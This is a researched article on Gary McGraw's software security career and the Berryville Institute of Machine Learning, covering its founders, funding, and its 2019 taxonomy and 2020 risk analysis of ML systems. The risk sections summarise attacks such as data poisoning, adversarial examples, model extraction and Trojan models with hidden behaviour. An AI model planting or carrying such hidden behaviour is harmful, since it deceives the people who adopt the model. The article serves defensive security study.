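# The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning: founders, organisation and work since 2019

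## Gary McGraw and software security before 2019

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) is a small nonprofit in Berryville, Virginia, that studies the security of machine learning (ML), the practice of building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing out its rules. Gary McGraw and three associates founded it in January 2019. McGraw had already spent more than two decades on the security of conventional software. In an interview with The Parallax, *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security*, he argued that the lessons of that work also applied to ML.

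### From neural networks to code scanners

McGraw trained in artificial intelligence rather than security. According to the vita McGraw (2026) keeps on his website, he earned a philosophy degree at the University of Virginia in 1988 and a doctorate in computer science and cognitive science at Indiana University in 1995, where his adviser was the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The earliest paper on the vita, an April 1990 technical report with Robert Montante and David Chalmers, explored recurrent neural networks. A neural network is a web of simple units whose connection strengths change as it trains on examples; in a recurrent one, signals also loop back, so earlier inputs affect how it handles later ones. His doctoral work was part of a different project, Letter Spirit, an attempt to write a program that could look at a few letters in an unfamiliar style, work out the style and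 design the rest of the alphabet to match.

McGraw has since described BIML's work as a return to this old field. The documents support that, though they record less work than he recalled. He told Rik Farrow, in an interview for the computing association USENIX, that he left Indiana with 50 publications, many of them on neural networks. His vita lists sixteen items from 1990 to 1995, including the dissertation, and only the 1990 report mentions neural networks in its title, though the vita may be selective.

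In the autumn of 1995 McGraw joined Reliable Software Technologies, a research company that relied entirely on federal grants in its early years and was later renamed Cigital. He told Farrow that he knew almost nothing about security when he arrived. The company had a grant from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, to find buffer overflows in code automatically.

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data of a certain length. In *Analyzing Programs for Vulnerability to Buffer Overrun Attacks*, McGraw's colleagues Ghosh and O'Connor illustrated the danger of overfilling one with a program that copies 2,000 characters into a buffer with room for 100. The program uses the standard C function strcpy, which does not check the length, so the other 1,900 characters overwrite whatever lies next in memory. That includes the return address, the location where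 the computer resumes once the current function ends. Random characters there will usually crash the program, but an attacker can insert an address that points back into the supplied data, and the computer will then run instructions of the attacker's choosing. Ghosh and O'Connor counted 25 advisories that listed this mistake as the cause, out of 81 that the response centre CERT had issued since 1995.

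Their tool used dynamic analysis. It ran a program, deliberately overran a chosen buffer and checked whether planted instructions executed. They tried it on wu-ftpd, a file-transfer server. An analyst picked 44 places in the code by hand, and the planted instructions executed at three of them. A closer reading of the code suggested that an outsider's input would be very unlikely to reach those three places intact. The tool relied on a person to choose where to test. Ghosh and O'Connor planned to automate that choice by scanning the source code, which was a step toward static analysis, where code is examined without being run.

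Cigital released a static scanner, ITS4, in February 2000. According to UC Davis' *ITS4* page, the scanner searched a file for calls known to be dangerous, such as strcpy, and then did rudimentary checking to decide how serious each one was. McGraw (2011), in *Technology Transfer*, called it the world's first security scanner for C and C++ code and "basically a glorified grep engine" (grep is a common text-search program). The claim to be first needs some care because that same month Wagner, Foster and colleagues (2000), in *A First Step Towards Automated Detection of Buffer Overrun Vulnerabilities*, presented a static method for C that had already found exploitable holes in a widely used package that an earlier audit by hand had missed. Ghosh and O'Connor had also cited static analysis at UC Davis for a different class of error. Cigital was one of several groups working on the problem, so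 McGraw's remark to Farrow that his team began "to invent static analysis" overstates its role.

Cigital did get its research into a commercial product. According to McGraw, federal money paid for work on a better prototype, Mjolner, until Cigital's own consultants could use it, under the new name SourceScope. Customers could not use it, and every attempt to sell it to them failed. In 2003 Cigital licensed SourceScope to a startup with four employees, all founders, that was backed by the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. The startup became Fortify. Its engineers took the code apart and spent years turning it into a usable tool, and Hewlett-Packard bought the company in 2010. McGraw chaired Fortify's technical advisory board from 2004 until the sale, so he had an interest in the story, though his account of the prototype is hardly flattering.

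### Penetrate and patch, and the alternative

Code scanning was part of a larger argument about when to deal with security. In the 1990s, companies usually put a barrier, such as a firewall, between attackers and vulnerable machines. Some went further and hired a "tiger team" to break into a system after its release, then patched the holes the team had used. McGraw (1998), in *Testing for security during development*, wanted to scrap this practice, which he called "penetrate and patch".

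Ghosh and O'Connor describe what happens when real attackers penetrate software. An expert finds a hole in a released program and writes an exploit for it. The exploit spreads, and people with no expertise can then use it. After enough break-ins for someone to notice, the vendor writes a patch, which administrators everywhere must install at their own expense. The cycle starts again with the patched version or the next release.

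The METU OpenCourseWare course notes *Data Protection and Security* list four problems with relying on patches. Developers can only patch problems they know about, patches often introduce new problems, they often fix the symptom and leave the cause, and many users never apply them. Automatic updates and more careful patches would help with much of this, but not with holes nobody has found yet. Break-in tests are a poor guide to those, because a team may find no holes in software that still has them.

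McGraw's alternative was "building security in", which meant designing security into software while it is being made. He defined software security as engineering software so that it keeps working correctly under malicious attack. He told Farrow that the idea for a book on the subject came from his two earlier books on the programming language Java. Java's designers were superb engineers but had still made security mistakes, and he could find nowhere they could have learned to avoid them. Viega and McGraw (2001) wrote *Building Secure Software* to fill that gap. According to the publisher's description, the book's thesis is that "bad software lies at the heart of all computer security problems".

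Sources disagree on when *Building Secure Software* was published. McGraw told The Parallax that he wrote it in 2000 and that it was the world's first book on software security. Bruen (2002), who reviewed it that January, dated it 2002. The bookseller O'Reilly lists it under September 2001, and the publisher's store lists it under its copyright year, 2002. It most likely came out in autumn 2001, with a 2002 copyright date on some editions, and McGraw was probably writing it in 2000. He had already published *Java Security* with Edward Felten in 1996.

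In *Software Security*, McGraw (2006) followed the argument of the 2001 book with a routine for developers. He proposed a set of practices, the "touchpoints", each attached to something a software project already produces. Teams add security requirements and "abuse cases", which describe what an attacker might try, to their list of requirements. They analyse the design for risks, review the code with a scanning tool, and add tests based on the risks to their test plans. Penetration testing and monitoring of the finished system in use come near the end. McGraw objected to penetration testing only as a substitute for the earlier work.

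Sources also disagree on how many books McGraw wrote. Farrow mentions eight in one place and twelve in another. The vita lists eight, plus a short management briefing from 1996, which would explain the nine implied by the author's note to his 2011 article, but nothing in the vita supports twelve. Synopsys' *Dr. Gary McGraw* (2017), a biography from his employer at the time, also gives eight. RSA Conference's *Gary McGraw* page describes him as "sometimes referred to as the father of software security", without saying by whom. His books and the early date of his work are better evidence of his standing than speakers' biographies, which are not a neutral source.

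### Bugs and flaws

Much of McGraw's method depends on distinguishing bugs, which are mistakes in the code, from flaws, which are mistakes in the design. The overflow above is a bug, and a programmer can fix it by changing one line to use a copying function that limits the copy to the buffer's length. A flaw can remain even if every line of code does what its author intended.

In *Architectural Risk Analysis*, the fifth chapter of *Software Security*, McGraw (2006) takes an example from a study of Diebold's electronic voting machines by Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University and his students. A voter inserted a smart card into the terminal, which collected the vote and then sent the card a command to change its status from active to cancelled. Someone who could make a valid card could program it to ignore the command, and so vote as many times as they liked. The design relied on a card the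 voter controlled to enforce the rule of one vote per person, so correcting a single line of code could not fix the flaw. Officials could not tell false votes from real ones afterwards, because the terminal stored a voter's serial number only if that voter decided not to vote.

McGraw put design flaws at half of all security problems and wrote that "You can't find design defects by staring at code". The 50% figure is best read as a practitioner's estimate. The chapter gives no count to support it, and the slide presentation *Building Security In Maturity Model* (McGraw and Chess, 2009) repeats it under the heading "We hold these truths to be self-evident". As for the second statement, Rubin's group found the voting flaw while analysing source code, and McGraw concedes in the same chapter that a code-level view is occasionally enough. His argument needs only the weaker claim that a tool which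 searches for dangerous calls will not detect a bad design, and that seems clearly right.

### Architectural risk analysis

McGraw prescribed architectural risk analysis (ARA) to find flaws. ARA is a part-by-part review of a system's design that lists and ranks what could go wrong. Many people call this threat modeling, a usage he disliked and blamed on Microsoft. He used "threat" to mean the person or agent who attacks, and "risk" to mean the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its impact.

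The work starts with a one-page diagram of the system, with boxes for the components and arrows for what passes between them. Drawing it is often harder than expected. McGraw recalls a review of an online share-trading system in Texas where only one person in a company of a hundred knew how all the parts fitted together. His team spent most of the first week interviewing that person.

Once they have the picture, the analysts do three things. First, they check the design against known attacks, using checklists such as Microsoft's STRIDE (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege). McGraw calls this attack resistance analysis, and he admits that it is good at finding known problems but poor at finding new ones. To find new ones, he relies on ambiguity analysis, in which at least two analysts study the system separately and then compare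 their accounts of how it works. He discovered this method in 1998, when he, John Viega and Brad Arkin were reviewing an early version of Java for smart cards on behalf of Visa. None of the standard attacks seemed to apply, but as the three explained the system to one another, they found that they disagreed about it, and the disagreements pointed to real risks. Finally, in weakness analysis, the analysts examine the outside software that the system depends on and what happens if the assumptions about that software are false.

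The next step is to rank the risks. *Risk Analysis in Software Design* (Verdon and McGraw, 2004) had described risk analysis as a decision-support tool for businesses, and the 2006 chapter illustrates this with a calculation of expected loss. In the example, a hole in a trading application lets an intruder make 100 unauthorised trades a year, and office staff catch and reverse each one at a cost of $150. The expected annual loss is $15,000, which a trading firm may reasonably decide to accept. McGraw considered such sums a rough yardstick at best. For probabilities he preferred three categories (high, medium and low), and he made fun of people who argue over decimals.

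He complained that experts usually did ARA ad hoc, so nobody could compare one team's results with another's. It's not clear that his version solves this problem. A shared sequence of steps helps, but he says that ambiguity analysis works best with very experienced analysts and that newcomers learn it best through apprenticeship. Two good teams could still produce different lists. The same doubt applies to the ARA of machine learning that BIML published in 2020.

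### Counting activities: BSIMM

McGraw developed the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) with Sammy Migues of Cigital and Brian Chess of Fortify. Unlike the touchpoints, which were recommendations, BSIMM recorded what companies actually did. The first report came out in March 2009. By 2011 the model described 109 activities and drew on more than 40 company programmes. According to its current publisher, Black Duck, the fifteenth edition covers 121 organisations and nearly 130 activities. A sixteenth edition has since come out.

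A typical activity is "make code review mandatory for all projects". An assessor can establish whether a firm does this, count the activities it does across the whole list and show the firm how it compares with others. BSIMM does not require any particular activity or score products. A firm could carry out many of the activities and still ship a program with a serious security hole, because BSIMM measures a firm's effort and habits, not how far they make its software safer. Cigital and Fortify also had a commercial interest, since Cigital sold consulting and Fortify sold a code scanner, and both correspond to activities on the list. That doesn't make the data wrong, but it is a reason not to treat a high count as proof of security.

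McGraw was Cigital's chief technology officer from 2001, and by his figure the company grew to about 500 people. On 30 November 2016, Synopsys, best known for chip-design software, announced that it had completed its purchase of Cigital on undisclosed terms (Synopsys, 2016). McGraw became vice president of security technology at Synopsys. He co-wrote three more editions of BSIMM, one issued by Cigital a month before the sale closed and two published afterwards, the last in October 2018. He resigned in January 2019, after 23 years with Cigital and Synopsys, according to *Business*, a page on his website.

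## How the institute was founded, staffed and funded

McGraw announced in December 2018 that he was leaving Synopsys, and from January he had time to return to machine learning (ML), which he had studied as a student. He told Farrow that he wanted to know what was going on in ML thirty years later and how people could claim so much progress. He and his associates read recent papers, including work on deep neural networks, which stack many layers of the simple units he had worked with around 1990. They decided that the people building these networks were "completely clueless" about security and that somebody had to write something down.

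McGraw explained the worry more fully to The Parallax a few months after the founding. If a bank trains a model on customers' financial records to decide who should get a loan, some of that confidential data remains in the model, and an attacker may recover it by working backwards from the model's behaviour. He said banks and other users were treating such models as black boxes, when they were software with parts that somebody could examine. He added that developers were building them without thinking about security, which reminded him of the software business in the early 1990s.

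"Clueless" is too strong for the field as a whole. In the same interview, McGraw acknowledged "a whole literature" on attacking ML systems through their data. McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) wrote in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* that theirs was not the first work on securing ML, and they cited a 2006 paper on whether machine learning can be secure. McGraw's narrower complaint is easier to defend. He objected that papers on attacks showed how to break a model but did not address how engineers should design a better one, or whether some of these systems could be fixed at all.

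The institute's name is partly a joking reference to the Santa Fe Institute, a well-known New Mexico centre for research on complex systems. BIML's logo is a cow with a large blotch on its side in the shape of Clarke County, where Berryville is located.

### Three lines of research

BIML set out to build a taxonomy of known attacks on ML, explore "a hypothesis of representation and ML risk", and carry out an architectural risk analysis of ML systems in general. *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, a set of slides for a talk (McGraw, 2023), still listed these three tasks four years later. BIML published the taxonomy in May 2019 and the risk analysis in January 2020.

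The work on representation, one of the institute's three original tasks, has gone more slowly. A representation is the pattern of activity inside a trained network that stands for a word, an image or other input. McGraw told Farrow in 2024, five years after the founding, that the group was considering several properties of these patterns. They included sparseness, where only a few of a network's many units are active at a time, and how widely the network spreads each item across its units. He said researchers know the theory and the code, but not how a trained network does what it does. He admitted that BIML had "crazy ideas" on the subject but nothing it was willing to defend in public yet.

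### Who the founders were

Lawfare's contributor biography of Harold Figueroa describes him as a former director of machine intelligence research who helped turn advances in ML and language science into products for intelligence use. Before that he worked at the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, where he developed widely used software for monitoring the environment through sound. The title page of the 2020 report prints "Ph.D." after his name, but according to Lawfare he earned a master's degree at Cornell and "worked toward his doctorate" in applied mathematics. That wording usually means that someone did not finish, so the title page may be wrong.

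Richie Bonett grew up in Berryville and works at Verisign, the company that runs the internet's .com registry. McGraw called Bonett a security engineer when he spoke to Farrow. A BIML press release from the same year, *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), gives Bonett's title as "Site Reliability Engineer", someone who keeps large computer services running. The two jobs overlap enough that the difference may just be loose wording.

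Much less is on record about Victor Shepardson. The 2020 report lists Shepardson as its third author but gives no degree, job or employer.

Katie McMahon's background is in sound and speech. She was a vice president at Shazam, the service that identifies songs from a short recording, and later president and chief operating officer of Native Voice. According to the press release, she also advises startups and holds patents in speech recognition, language understanding and augmented reality. The release lists McMahon, McGraw, Figueroa and Bonett as founders of BIML, but not Shepardson.

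The earlier documents point to a different group of four:

| Date | Document | People besides McGraw | Their role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Interview with The Parallax | "three associates", unnamed | co-creators of BIML |
| August 2019 | Article in the magazine *Computer*, listed by McGraw | Bonett, Figueroa, Shepardson | authors |
| January 2020 | Report by McGraw and colleagues | Figueroa, Shepardson, Bonett | authors |
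| January 2024 | Press release by BIML | Figueroa, Bonett, McMahon | founders |
| July 2024 | Article in *Computer*, listed by McGraw | Bonett, Figueroa, McMahon | authors |

The original three associates were most likely Figueroa, Shepardson and Bonett. Both publications from the institute's first year carry exactly those names, which fit the number in the interview. McMahon could have taken part in 2019 without writing anything, but then McGraw would have had four associates, unless one of the other three joined after the founding. The press release is also unreliable on biography, since it credits McGraw with twelve books, a figure his own vita does not support. Its writer may have used "founded by" for the people running BIML in 2024.

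None of these documents gives a date for McMahon's arrival or Shepardson's departure, but both probably happened between January 2020 and January 2024. The departure itself is inferred from Shepardson's absence from the later lists.

### How the institute works

BIML is more like a reading group that also publishes than a laboratory with a staff. Its members meet on Fridays to discuss a few new scientific papers. According to BIML, the work began with a review of the existing literature, and the group still adds each paper it reads to an annotated bibliography on its website. The members occasionally write something longer. In the 2020 report, they say they did the work mostly for themselves, to organise their own thinking.

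The institute gives its results away for free. The 2020 report has a Creative Commons Attribution-Share Alike licence, so anyone may copy, adapt or sell the text, provided they credit the authors and release any adapted version on the same terms. A company can therefore use the list of risks in its internal guidelines without asking permission or paying.

When McGraw spoke to Farrow in 2024, he described only Figueroa as a full-time member. McGraw was "officially retired", Bonett had a job at Verisign, and McMahon was advising startups. It is unclear whether BIML paid Figueroa a salary. The group also relies on outside readers. Six people commented on drafts of the 2020 report, including Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who, like McGraw, had been a doctoral student of Douglas Hofstadter.

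In early 2021 the institute took on three interns from colleges and high schools. Lynn (2021), in *Introducing a BIML University Scholar*, reposted BIML's announcement about one of them, Trinity Shroud, a senior at the University of South Alabama who competed on its cybersecurity team. She was to document the university's and BIML's research interests in ML security, cross-reference them and list 10 to 15 possible joint projects. A faculty member and a BIML researcher would supervise her jointly, and BIML set aside a $2,000 scholarship for the work. The job was more preparation for collaboration than research, which matches the institute's stated aim of building "a bridge to academia". The announcement came at the start of the internship, so it doesn't show whether any of the joint projects went ahead.

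BIML also tries to reach people who don't read technical reports. It made a video series, *BIML in the Barn*, in 2021 and 2022. In March 2026, McGraw revived a software security podcast that he had hosted from 2006 to 2018, this time under the institute's name (*Silver Bullet Security Podcast 154*, McGraw, 2026). The new episodes cover ML security.

### Legal form and money

On his website McGraw describes BIML as "organized as a 501(c)3 in the Commonwealth of Virginia". States charter nonprofit corporations, while 501(c)(3) is a section of the federal tax code. An organisation that qualifies under it pays no federal income tax on its charitable work, and its donors can usually deduct their gifts. It must serve a charitable, educational or scientific purpose, and may not pass its earnings to insiders or campaign for political candidates. McGraw does not say when BIML became exempt, so it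 is uncertain whether it had this status from the start.

The one large gift on record came from Open Philanthropy, a big American grantmaker, which recommended $150,000 for research on ML security led by McGraw. Two of its staff, Catherine Olsson and Daniel Dewey, investigated the case for the grant. The money was for the three tasks BIML had set itself at the start. It came through Open Philanthropy's team on potential risks from advanced AI, which hoped the research would "help advance the field of machine learning security".

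The date of BIML's grant is harder to establish. Open Philanthropy described all three tasks as future work, which would fit a date before May 2019, when the taxonomy came out. But McGraw described the same tasks in almost the same words in his July 2023 slides, long after the group had finished two of them. The wording probably began as BIML's standard description of itself, which would make it poor evidence for the date. The acknowledgements in the 2020 report list the six readers but no funder. This is slight evidence that the grant came after the report, though authors sometimes leave out their funders.

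$150,000 is a substantial sum for a group this small, but it would not pay even one experienced engineer for the whole period since 2019. BIML must have had other income, or members who worked for little or nothing, or both. Its tax returns would help to clarify this. Most 501(c)(3) organisations file a yearly Form 990, a public document that gives total income, spending and officers' pay, though public charities can withhold donors' names. The smallest, with receipts normally no more than $50,000 a year, may instead file a short electronic notice without detailed accounts. No return from BIML has been found, nor has the name of another donor or a corporate sponsor.

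### McGraw's outside interests

McGraw calls himself "a fiercely independent participant in the software security conversation" and has described BIML as completely independent. He also advises and invests in companies that sell security products, which can be compatible with independence, depending on how the term is defined.

His website lists these interests. He chaired the board of Ntrepid, a private security technology company, from before BIML existed until at least the 2019 interview, and he still lists it among his investments. Through his company gemvest, he also holds stakes in Protopia AI, which sells data protection for AI systems, and Secure Code Warrior, which trains programmers to write safer code. He chaired Secure Code Warrior's technical advisory board for five years, until the company disbanded it in 2023. He also chaired the technical advisory board of Red Sift, an email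 security firm, from May 2022 to January 2026.

McGraw's advisory posts change often. An earlier biography, Dark Reading's *Gary McGraw Ph.D*, lists six companies: CalypsoAI, Legit, Irius Risk, Maxmyinterest, Protopia AI and Red Sift. By November 2026, *No Security Meter for AI* (McGraw, 2026), the notice for a talk at Purdue University, listed only three: Maxmyinterest, Starseer and Vaultree. Acquisitions explain part of the change, since F5 bought CalypsoAI in September 2025 and ThreatModeler bought Irius Risk in January 2026.

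Some of these firms work on subjects close to BIML's. Starseer is building tools to observe what happens inside neural networks, including large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. BIML warned in a 2024 press release that companies cannot see or control many of the risks inside the LLMs they buy. Anyone who accepts this warning has a reason to want tools like Starseer's. Irius Risk, whose technical advisory board McGraw chaired, sold software for threat modeling, which BIML recommends under the name "architectural risk analysis".

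None of this is evidence that a company shaped BIML's conclusions. McGraw was arguing for design reviews long before he advised any of these firms, and the main demand in the press release is for regulation of the companies that build LLMs, not for the purchase of a product. He also lists his interests on his personal website, which many advisers do not do, but the press release describes him as a security veteran and author without mentioning any current advisory post or investment. BIML may well be independent in the sense that no company owns it or directs its research, but its best-known member has a financial interest in the market it writes about.

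## The first risk analysis of machine learning, 2019 to 2023

BIML's first publication was the taxonomy of known attacks on ML, in May 2019. It dealt with attacks on ML systems themselves and left out attacks on the software frameworks and hardware they run on. The taxonomy distinguishes manipulation attacks, which change how a system behaves, from extraction attacks, which get secret information out of it. Either kind can target the inputs to a working system, the data it learned from or the trained model itself. That makes six categories, which McGraw and his three co-authors described in the magazine *Computer* that August:

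| Target | Manipulation | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Altering a stop sign so that a car's software misreads it | Working back from a recommended drug dose to a patient's medical details |
| Training data | Publishing bogus figures for a financial forecasting model to learn from | Recovering details of the records a model learned from |
| Model | Publishing a free model with hidden behaviour, for others to adopt | Copying a company's private model by studying its answers |

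The scheme separates two attacks that researchers had both called "model inversion", one that recovers a system's inputs and one that recovers its training data. A hospital would need to handle these differently, since the first exposes the patient a doctor is treating and the second exposes the patients whose records were used to train the model.

Some attacks are harder to classify. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations on Twitter, and users soon taught it to post racist messages. Each tweet was both an input and a piece of training data. McGraw and colleagues later distinguished the two kinds of attack by their effects. Input manipulation changes how a system responds to the malicious input, while data manipulation, which includes the attack on Tay, changes how it responds to later ones.

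The 2019 article promised "real-world data about how fielded systems are attacked", but Tay is the only such incident it describes. Most of its other examples come from research papers. When The Parallax asked McGraw whether anyone had hacked ML algorithms, he too pointed to academic work. He said that BIML had "thought of a new attack", which would plant hidden behaviour in an open-source model. BIML may have come up with the idea independently, but it wasn't new. The institute's 2020 report cites a 2017 paper by Gu and colleagues on this weakness.

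The US standards agency, NIST (2019), issued its own draft taxonomy that October. It also covered defences, consequences and how much an attacker knows about the target. McGraw and colleagues called it helpful but considered theirs simpler and better suited to engineers. NIST replaced the draft with a new one in March 2023.

### The 2019 article and the bibliography

The article in *Computer* also set out BIML's hypothesis about representation. Engineers usually test a model on examples held back from the same collection as the training data. A good score shows that the model has not simply memorised its examples, but it does not guarantee that the model will work on data of a different kind. Attackers can look for kinds of input that nobody tested.

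McGraw and his co-authors suspected that networks are easy to fool because their representations mix useful information with irrelevant detail. A little noise in an image can make a network mistake a turtle for a rifle. As a defence, they suggested measuring how typical each input is of the training data, which might catch poisoned examples during training and later give a warning when the system receives inputs unlike its training data. They also suggested removing irrelevant variation from the input before it reaches the network. They noted that statisticians have long handled outliers in similar ways. In a passage headed "Wild speculation", they compared the idea to animal senses, which pick up only a limited range of sound and light.

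The article reports no experiments on any of this, so it is best read as a research proposal. It lists Figueroa and Shepardson as employees of Ntrepid, whose board McGraw chaired, so three of the four authors had ties to the same company.

According to *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024), BIML's annotated bibliography covers hundreds of papers and gives the group's opinion of them. People complained that they could not read 300 papers, so BIML picks five to start with and keeps that list current. The opinions can be blunt. In *Latest Posts by @cigitalgem*, McGraw's social media feed, a new entry calls a *Nature* paper by Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues "a very naive approach to feedback loops".

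### Nine components

BIML's main work of this period was *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*. The report is dated 13 January 2020, but BIML gives its publication date as 20 January.

The risk analysis covers the security of ML, not the use of ML for security. A company that trains a model to detect intruders is using ML for security, while the security of ML concerns whether an intruder can fool that model or extract confidential data from it. McGraw and colleagues complained that some earlier work had confused the two.

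The institute's researchers included accidents as well as attacks, reasoning that an unreliable system cannot be secure. In a 2022 talk, McGraw objected for the same reason to the field's usual name, "adversarial machine learning", which implies that somebody must be attacking. He prefers "machine learning security".

The institute analysed a generic ML system, hoping that its risks would apply to almost any specific one. It divided the system into nine components. Engineers clean and convert raw data from the world (dataset assembly), then split the result into datasets for training, validation and testing. A learning algorithm uses the training set to build a model, and evaluation checks how well the model works. Once the system is in use, an inference algorithm applies the model to new inputs and produces outputs.

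Each risk has a label made up of its component, a number and a short name, such as [raw:8:looping]. The counts per component that McGraw gave in a 2021 talk add up to 68, and ten more risks concern the system as a whole, for a total of 78. The report lists 79, because two different risks of the inference algorithm are both numbered 3. Several cross-references also give the wrong number. These errors are small, but they matter because the labels are meant to let engineers refer to risks precisely.

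A bigger weakness is the ranking. BIML says it ranked the risks within each component, but it gives no scores and does not explain the order. McGraw had defined risk as probability multiplied by impact, but a generic system has no particular owner who could lose money or customers. An engineer would have to estimate probability and impact for a real system and rank the risks again.

### Google's translation system as an example

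To show how the generic model fits a real system, the authors matched its components to Google's Neural Machine Translation, the system behind Google Translate at the time. They stopped there and called the risk analysis itself "a straightforward exercise". Here is one way to begin it, with a risk from their list for each component:

| Component | In Google's system | Risks listed | One that applies |
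|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Text from Google's collections, including Wikipedia and news articles | 13 | Looping: the system's own translations come back as training data |
| Dataset assembly | Pairing sentences in two languages and splitting words into pieces | 8 | Encoding integrity: a conversion drops the accents from Spanish |
| Datasets | A training set and a test set | 7 | Dissimilarity: a test set too much like the training set hides overfitting |
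| Learning algorithm | Two recurrent networks and an attention module | 11 | Reproducibility: others cannot repeat the result |
| Evaluation | BLEU, an automatic score for translations | 7 | Science: the score is a poor guide to quality |
| Inputs | Sentences to translate | 5 | Controlled input: an attacker chooses the text |
| Model | Millions of learned parameters, plus settings | 5 | Steal the box: a rival copies the model from its answers |
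| Inference algorithm | The service people use as Google Translate | 5 (6 in print) | User risk: people reveal their text to Google |
| Outputs | Translated sentences | 7 | Direct attack: someone alters a translation before it reaches the user |
| Whole system | All of the above together | 10 | Overconfidence: users trust the translation too much |

Looping shows why it helps to follow information from one component to the next. Someone translates a page with Google's system and posts the result online. Google later collects that page as an example of natural writing, and the next version of the system learns to repeat its predecessor's mistakes. No attacker is involved, and each component may be working as its designers intended. BIML advises engineers to look for such loops, but admits that they can arise unnoticed when both the data and the output are public.

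It is less certain that this happened to Google. BIML calls it a rumour when describing the risk and a fact on the next page, without citing a source in either place. The mechanism is plausible in any case, and BIML put a similar risk at the top of its 2024 list for large language models.

### Why the authors put data first

McGraw and colleagues concluded that the security of an ML system depends more on its data than on its learning algorithm. The system learns its behaviour from examples, so anyone who can change the examples can change the behaviour without changing the code.

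Data can also be the easiest part of an ML system to reach. The analysis draws a comparison with robbers, who often prefer a convenience store to a bank because the store has fewer guards, even though it holds less cash. Similarly, a company may protect its finished model well but train it on public web pages that anybody can edit. An attacker who edits those pages before the company collects them doesn't need to break into the company.

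In Dark Reading's *Expert Insights*, McGraw attributed "60% or more of overall security risk" to the data that a system uses in training, testing and operation. He introduced the figure as his view, and it is a judgement rather than a measurement. The argument for taking data seriously doesn't depend on the exact share. Raw data, dataset assembly, datasets and inputs account for 33 of the 78 listed risks, or 42%, but this count is a poor measure of their share of overall risk because some risks matter far more than others.

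McGraw usually began reviews of conventional software by checking the code with a scanning tool. For ML, he recommended starting with an architectural risk analysis, because a code scanner will not find a poisoned dataset.

### The top ten risks

The authors picked ten risks as the most important:

1. Adversarial examples: inputs with small changes that cause a wrong answer.
2. Data poisoning: tampering with the data a system learns from.
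3. Online system manipulation: gradually misleading a system that keeps learning while in use.
4. Transfer learning attack: exploiting the ready-made model on which a system is based.
5. Data confidentiality: leaks of sensitive training data through the model.
6. Data trustworthiness: unreliable sources or sensors.
7. Reproducibility: results that others cannot repeat.
8. Overfitting: memorising the training data instead of learning from it.
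9. Encoding integrity: distortions introduced while preparing the data.
10. Output integrity: tampering with answers after the system produces them.

Adversarial examples rank first among the ten risks, although the authors also complain that these attacks get so much attention that the other risks are overlooked. Six of the remaining nine involve raw data, dataset assembly or datasets.

Data poisoning can happen in any of those three components. An attacker might publish false information where a company is likely to collect it, or bias the labels that people attach to examples. An employee could also poison the data. The institute advises engineers to ask what fraction of the training data an attacker could control. It also recommends automatic checks for unusual values, but subtle poisoning is hard to detect, and an attacker who knows how a filter works can design data to pass it.

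Instead of training a model from scratch, companies often save money by taking one that somebody else has trained and adjusting it for a narrower task. A transfer learning attack exploits this practice. If the original model is public, an attacker can study it and devise inputs that also fool the company's private version. The original may also be a Trojan, a model that does its advertised job well but contains hidden behaviour that its maker can exploit later. The main advice is that people who publish models should describe exactly what the models do, which would help with honest publishers but not with the maker of a Trojan.

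McGraw's example of the bank's loan model illustrates the risk to data confidentiality. Even if access to the original records is restricted, an attacker may be able to recover details from them by sending the finished model well-chosen queries. Confidence scores make this easier. A doctor may want to know that a model's confidence in a diagnosis is only 55%, but an attacker can use the same number to work out what the model has learned. The institute suggests logging queries and reviewing them for leaks, but warns that the log is itself a privacy risk.

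They considered differential privacy more promising. This technique adds random noise so that an observer cannot tell from the results whether any particular person's data was used. They did not present it as a complete solution, since a useful model of sensitive data must reveal something about that data.

Encoding integrity problems can arise without an attacker. Suppose a team trains a program to tell dogs from cats and includes the technical information stored with each photo. If the dogs come from high-resolution stock photos and the cats mostly from Facebook memes, the program may learn to classify photos by their resolution instead of the animal. It would do well on test photos from the same sources but fail on pictures people took themselves.

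The report is less helpful on solutions. It lists controls for most components, some as vague as "Protect your data sources if you can", but none for outputs or system-wide risks. McGraw acknowledged in Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems* that the work was mainly about identifying risks, which he called "more than half the battle". That seems optimistic for a problem like data confidentiality, where the authors say there are "no magic solutions".

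The second half of the report adapts ten general principles from *Building Secure Software* to ML, such as giving each part of a system only the access it needs. An ordinary system no longer needs its training data after training, so engineers should cut off its access to that data.

### Adam Shostack's review

Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modeling, published the most detailed outside assessment of the report in February 2020. In *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he called it "an important step" towards systematic security analysis of ML. He and McGraw had argued about terminology before, but he used the report's terms and saw little value in fighting over them.

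His main criticism was that the risks overlap. He could not tell which problems belonged under the confidentiality of raw data and which under its storage, since insecure storage is one way to lose confidentiality. Tampering with inputs appeared under several components, which made the list feel redundant. He recognised that also analysing the flows between components would have reduced the overlap but increased the repetition.

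Shostack also found that the list mixed things an attacker might do, things that might go wrong, and consequences such as legal trouble. A few names puzzled him, including "trustworthiness" for tampering with data. These objections are fair, because a team that wants to count its risks or divide them among engineers would have to reorganise the list first.

He was also unsure how anyone was supposed to use the report. A team can work through the six categories of Microsoft's STRIDE checklist in a meeting, but working through 78 risks would be a much longer project. He considered the report more useful as an analysis than as a tool for doing one, though he thought somebody could build a tool from its core. He expected ML security specialists to get the most out of the report. He called his criticisms "challenges, not fatal flaws" and suggested testing how well the document worked for its intended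 readers, but there is no sign that BIML did so.

Shostack made two mistakes. He asked the authors to connect the top ten to the longer list, then added a correction when he saw they already had. He also treated the ten system-wide risks as separate from the 78, which include them.

No published reply to Shostack has turned up, but BIML adopted one of his suggestions. He had complained that the lists needed names and called the long one the "BIML-78". McGraw was using that name in his slides by July 2022, and BIML uses it on its website.

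### Talks and uptake

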